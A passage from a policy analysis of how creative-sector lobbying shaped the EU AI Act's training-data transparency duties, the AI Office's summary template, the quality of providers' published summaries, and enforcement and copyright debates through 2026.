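| Lighter duties for small and open-source developers | Creative Commons and COMMUNIA | Partly: simpler compliance for small companies, but no open-source exemption from the policy or summary |

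Article 53 included none of the rightsholders' demands for information about individual works or for shifting the burden of proof to AI companies. These were also the most expensive demands for developers. In July 2025, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a stronger version of the presumption of use that rightsholders had sought. His non-binding draft report said that companies that fail to meet certain transparency duties should face a presumption they cannot rebut, according to MLex's *AI firms should face irrebuttable presumption of copyright use, EU lawmaker says* (2025).

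The opt-out was the creative workers' clearest defeat. Keller argued that the reference to Article 4(3) should end the debate over whether the exception covers AI training, because a legislature that tells AI developers to respect the opt-out clearly believes that the exception applies to them. This is a strong argument about what lawmakers assumed in 2023, but it does not show that the exception covers every stage of development. The European Copyright Society accepts that the exception applies to training but thinks it may not cover every stage. In return, creative workers got a useful statement in Recital 105 that providers need authorisation from owners who have opted out before mining their works.

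### Did the letters influence the text?

Parliament had adopted the idea of a summary five weeks before the industry coalition's first letter, so the signatories cannot take credit for it. From July 2023 onwards they were defending an existing clause, though it is harder to establish whether their letters helped it survive.

The institutions' publications on the trilogue contain little about lobbying. The Spanish presidency explained its compromise of 28 November by citing Parliament's position, the Council's position and "most recent feedback from the delegations", meaning the national governments. Bertuzzi attributes the survival of binding rules to Parliament's united refusal to exempt the most powerful models while smaller companies carried the regulatory burden. That refusal is enough to explain the result without the letters, although they may have strengthened members' resolve.

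Recital 106 is the provision that the letters are most likely to have influenced directly. By December it contained almost exactly what the industry coalition had asked for on the copyright policy in July. But European AI companies also stood to gain from a rule that prevented foreign competitors from training under looser laws, so the resemblance alone does not show who proposed the rule.

Only COMMUNIA claims a specific success, writing in December 2023 that lawmakers had "listened to our calls" to cover all training data. The change matches its advice, but others had found the same practical problem in Parliament's wording, and a negotiator looking for a workable text could have reached the same conclusion. In *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU Member States*, an article for the Irish collecting society IMRO, Banks (2024) reports that GESAC argued for the transparency duties but does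 not credit it with securing them.

In France, rightsholders had an ally in the culture ministry, whose opposition may have made it harder for the economy ministry to hold out. The French organisations had sent copies of their letter to ministers, but MLex describes the culture ministry as traditionally close to rightsholders, so it probably did not need a letter to take their side. The evidence of influence is stronger for the wording on trade secrets, which favoured AI companies and which a news agency traced to a particular government.

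### The letters of January and February 2024

The December deal could still fail. France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse it before the winter break because they had not seen a final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. In January France sought allies to help it win concessions or reject the agreement. Under the Council's voting rules, four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. The three countries were well above that share and needed only one more state.

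Organisations that had asked for much more now campaigned for the compromise because rejecting it would have been far more likely to leave rightsholders with weaker duties, or none, than to reopen the question of listing individual works. Negotiators had already settled the articles, and Belgium was offering governments a choice between accepting the text and rejecting it. Parliament also had to finish before the European elections in June.

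In the German letter of 26 January, the Copyright Initiative and its co-signatories asked Chancellor Scholz and his ministers to approve the text "without further restrictions" at the expense of artists and media professionals. They called the compromise a step in the right direction and the "absolute minimum level of protection". In response to the argument about protecting national AI companies, they cited a government estimate that the cultural and creative sector added €106.4 billion in value, second only to vehicle construction.

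Four days later Volker Wissing, the digital minister and one of the letter's addressees, announced that Germany would support the Act. According to Bertuzzi, Wissing had to drop his reservations because he was isolated within the governing coalition, although the timing suggests a connection to the letter.

The enlarged industry coalition wrote to all member states on 1 February. In IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), the coalition described the duties on general-purpose AI models as "light-touch obligations" and "a minimum basis" for ensuring that developers respect rights and seek authorisation. It also argued that the duties would help both AI companies and creators by encouraging licensing.

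"Light-touch" accurately described a duty to publish a summary, and the term was also useful. It could reassure governments worried about Mistral or Aleph Alpha that the rules would cost little. The coalition's members could take it to mean that the campaign was unfinished, since a minimum leaves room to ask for more.

The outcome was uncertain until the end (Kroet, 2024), but the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. At the same meeting, the Commission declared that the template for the summary would balance business confidentiality against the exercise of copyright holders' rights. France repeated its support for that declaration in May, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2024).

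## What became of the demands in the template and the published summaries?

After negotiators settled Article 53, the signatories turned to the AI Office's template for the summary, because a strict template could still require some of the detail that negotiators had refused.

In its statement of 13 March 2024, published by IMPALA, the industry coalition asked for a template that would let rightsholders enforce their rights, and for creative sectors to be "formally and directly involved" in drafting it. The coalition described the required summary as covering "the works used for training", although the Act refers to content.

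Creative workers' federations expected less from the template. In their *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act*, issued shortly before the Act came into force, they promised to stay vigilant about the template. But they thought that even a well-implemented Act would be only a "temporary fix" unless the law also guaranteed consent and payment.

The letter of 29 October 2024, published by CISAC, called for "meaningful" implementation of the Act. The signatories hoped this would produce a healthy licensing market. They did not repeat the 2023 demand for lists of works or say how much detail would count as meaningful.

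By then, the AI Office's public consultation on general-purpose AI models, which covered the template, had been closed for six weeks. It drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office then took comments on its draft from 111 stakeholders, including rightsholders, AI companies, academics and public authorities. Rightsholders were therefore consulted on much the same terms as everyone else, and the AI Office drafted the template.

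### The template, part by part

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. Providers must use it and cover every stage of training. They do not have to report material that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless they also train the model on it. The template does not require the record of such "input" that the press organisations had asked for in 2023.

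In the first part, on general information, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the date of its latest data and describes the languages covered. It also states the types of content and picks a size range for text, images, audio and video. The ranges are very wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), so a model trained on 2 billion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 9 trillion.

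The second part covers the sources of the data, and the detail required varies a lot between them:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any such licences, and for which media (text, images, audio, video) |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
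| Material crawled from the web | Crawlers, their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Which of its services the data came from |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as media the provider digitised itself | A narrative description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data a provider used in any one medium, so a provider would never have to name more than 33 text datasets. The rule could still help the book trade with its complaint about piracy, because a pirate library offered as a free download appears to fit the template's definition of a public dataset, and providers would have to name any large one they used.

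The template requires the least detail about licensed data because, according to the Commission, the rightsholders are parties to the licences and already know about them. That reasoning works for a record company or a newspaper group, so the form suits companies that own rights better than it suits the people who created the works. A novelist whose publisher has licensed its whole catalogue, for example, may not be a party to any licence, and she would find only a tick beside "text" in the summary.

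In the last part, on data processing, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, which can include unauthorised copies of protected works. These descriptions can be general. The provider also states whether it has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act.

### The list of websites

The list of crawled domains is the part of the template closest to what rightsholders wanted in 2023. A provider ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

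If a large company and a small company each crawled 2 million domains, the large one would have to name 200,000, while the small one would need to name only 1,000. The cap of 1,000 reduces the number a small company must name once it has crawled more than 20,000 domains.

A national newspaper with a large archive has a good chance of appearing in such a list, but a novelist's own website, with a few dozen pages, probably falls below the cut-off. If she writes a blog on a big hosting platform, the list may show only the platform, because entries take the form "example.com".

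The list also leaves out websites whose pages come from Common Crawl, a free archive that is one of the main sources of web pages in training data. Because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, a provider that takes pages from it has to name the archive but not the websites in it. Rightsholders could search the archive themselves, but they would need to know which of its many versions the provider had used.

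How to rank the domains is also unclear. The AI Office's earlier draft required the top 10% for each medium separately, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. The final template requires one ranking "in a representative manner across all modalities", and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that this wording had left people unsure of its scope. Open Future, the think tank that had welcomed the December 2023 wording, sees a loophole. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso argues that a provider could publish a single combined list that omits sites that matter only for images or video. The template also does not specify a unit for the ranking. Ranking by file size would favour video sites, and ranking by tokens would probably favour text.

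For domains not on the list, the explanatory notice recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped protected content from a given domain and used it for training. This would give the novelist much of the information she lacks, at least about her own website. But the mechanism is voluntary, and it works by domain, not by title. To find out about a pirated copy, she would have to guess which site the provider had taken it from. The notice adds that rightsholders keep their other remedies, such as the right to information under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, but using that right generally means going to court.

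### The coalition's rejection and the Commission's reasons

Six days after the template's publication, 40 organisations rejected it, along with the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines. In the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they said the Commission had "largely ignored" their feedback. They called it "simply untrue" that the template would give sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training, and they asked Parliament and the member states to challenge the process. The European Writers' Council and the actors' and musicians' federations FIA and FIM signed the statement alongside the record companies and publishers, though they had not signed the October 2024 letter. The statement does not specify which details the template should have included.

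In the notice, the Commission defends its approach by arguing that Article 53(1)(d) requires only a "summary", so requiring details of specific works would go beyond it. It also argues that it had to take account of trade secrets under Recital 107. It therefore required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights.

The Commission has the better legal argument on lists of works, because a list of every work is not a summary and Recital 108 rules out a work-by-work assessment. The coalition has a stronger case on Recital 107's other aim, helping copyright holders enforce their rights, because the template does little for those whose works are on small websites or in private datasets. The Commission could have kept separate domain lists for text, images, audio and video without requiring anyone to name a single work. It also oversells the template in its *General FAQ*,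 which promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". The template requires only general descriptions of most private datasets and almost nothing about licensed ones.

Open Future took a position between the two. It had drafted a blueprint with the Mozilla Foundation, and credited the AI Office with adopting the blueprint's categories of data and its coverage of every stage of training. But it thought industry lobbying had then weakened the template's substance. The blueprint would have required disclosure of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000 of them, for each medium, and more information about licensed data.

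The think tank also objected to the timetable. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and they may leave gaps if the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. Warso warned that companies might present new versions as updates of old models to gain time.

### What providers have published

For the first few months, the largest developers published almost nothing about their training data. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models with only a short passage on the subject. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Warso and Keller, Open Future, 2025) quotes these passages in full. OpenAI's description for GPT-5 was one sentence long. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice, and Warso and Keller suspected that each was waiting for another to go first. They also doubted that full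 summaries would reveal trade secrets, since they believed all the major developers train on much the same public data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on the published summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz at Mozilla. After an exhaustive search, they had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. All five came from developers of small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

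The group grades each summary on 242 questions, which *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25. For example, whether the date is in the right format has a weight of 1, and whether the provider has listed its top domains has a weight of 25. The score is the share of the available points that the summary earns.

Each summary gets two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 60% a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+. Four questions, each with the maximum weight, concern the list of domains. They are split between the two grades, so a provider that leaves out the list loses points on both.

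When grading a summary, Blankvoort and colleagues assume it is correct unless it contains discrepancies, so an A+ does not show that it is true. They also give points for optional details, such as the sources of individual works, so a C does not by itself show that a provider has broken the law. The weights are their own judgement, and Mozilla, which funded the project, had helped write the more demanding blueprint.

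By 7 August 2026, days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and considered 20 more to be missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, and some did not identify their crawlers, which website owners need to know to block them. Others described their filtering of illegal content with phrases such as "may use", so readers could not tell whether they had filtered anything. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

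The number of summaries has since doubled. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 in early December, of which the group had graded 64. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries were Microsoft's, several of them for older Phi models. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too.

The quality of the published summaries has not kept up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral all received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received the best grades, which shows that a provider can fill in the template well. However, these developers may have less to hide or lose than a company facing copyright suits.

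In an analysis it calls preliminary, the group also counted 46 models without a summary, 14 of them Google's. Some of these missing summaries may not be breaches, because a provider does not need a new summary for every version if an existing one covers the same data.

The December page does not update the August finding about websites, but the finding still held for one of the most important new models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a month after enforcement began. In the field for the most relevant domains, OpenAI lists kinds of site, including "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals", but names no specific sites. OpenAI may be relying on the notice, which refers to a summary of domain names in "narrative form". But the template requires providers to list the top 10% of names and suggests a downloadable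 file, so it is hard to see how this answer complies.

Other answers are also weak. OpenAI names Common Crawl but gives no version or link. When asked whether it has licences from rightsholders, it ticks "other", a box that is not in the Commission's form, instead of "yes" or "no". It says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but does not explain how it obtained the earliest material.

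In the summary, OpenAI usefully identifies its crawler, GPTBot, and publicly commits to respecting robots.txt instructions addressed to it. OpenAI also says it used a US government list of piracy markets to help filter out infringing sites. The novelist could check whether her website blocks GPTBot, but she could not tell whether OpenAI had copied her book, where it got the copy, or whether it did so before or after she opted out. In *Like Company v Google*, the Advocate General pointed to the published summaries as a way of checking whether developers respect opt-outs, but OpenAI's summary does not allow that check.

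### Enforcement and the return to copyright law

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

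Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions, but did not name them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. Starting with these developers is sensible, since a missing summary is easier to prove than an inadequate one. But a company that publishes a vague summary and answers informal questions would meet neither criterion, and vagueness is the main fault in the large developers' summaries.

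The AI Office may have as long as ten years to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to that maximum. None of these accounts reports a fine over a training-data summary.

The argument has moved back to copyright law, which the Commission had declined to reopen in 2023. On 10 March 2026 Parliament voted for a resolution urging new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The resolution is not binding, so it cannot impose an itemised list of works or the irrebuttable presumption of use from Axel Voss's 2025 draft. The Commission would have to propose either measure, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

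In September the Commission opened a consultation that covered the use of copyrighted content in AI and ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks after it closed, 11 member states called for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Germany, one of the 11, had opposed binding duties on foundation models three years earlier.
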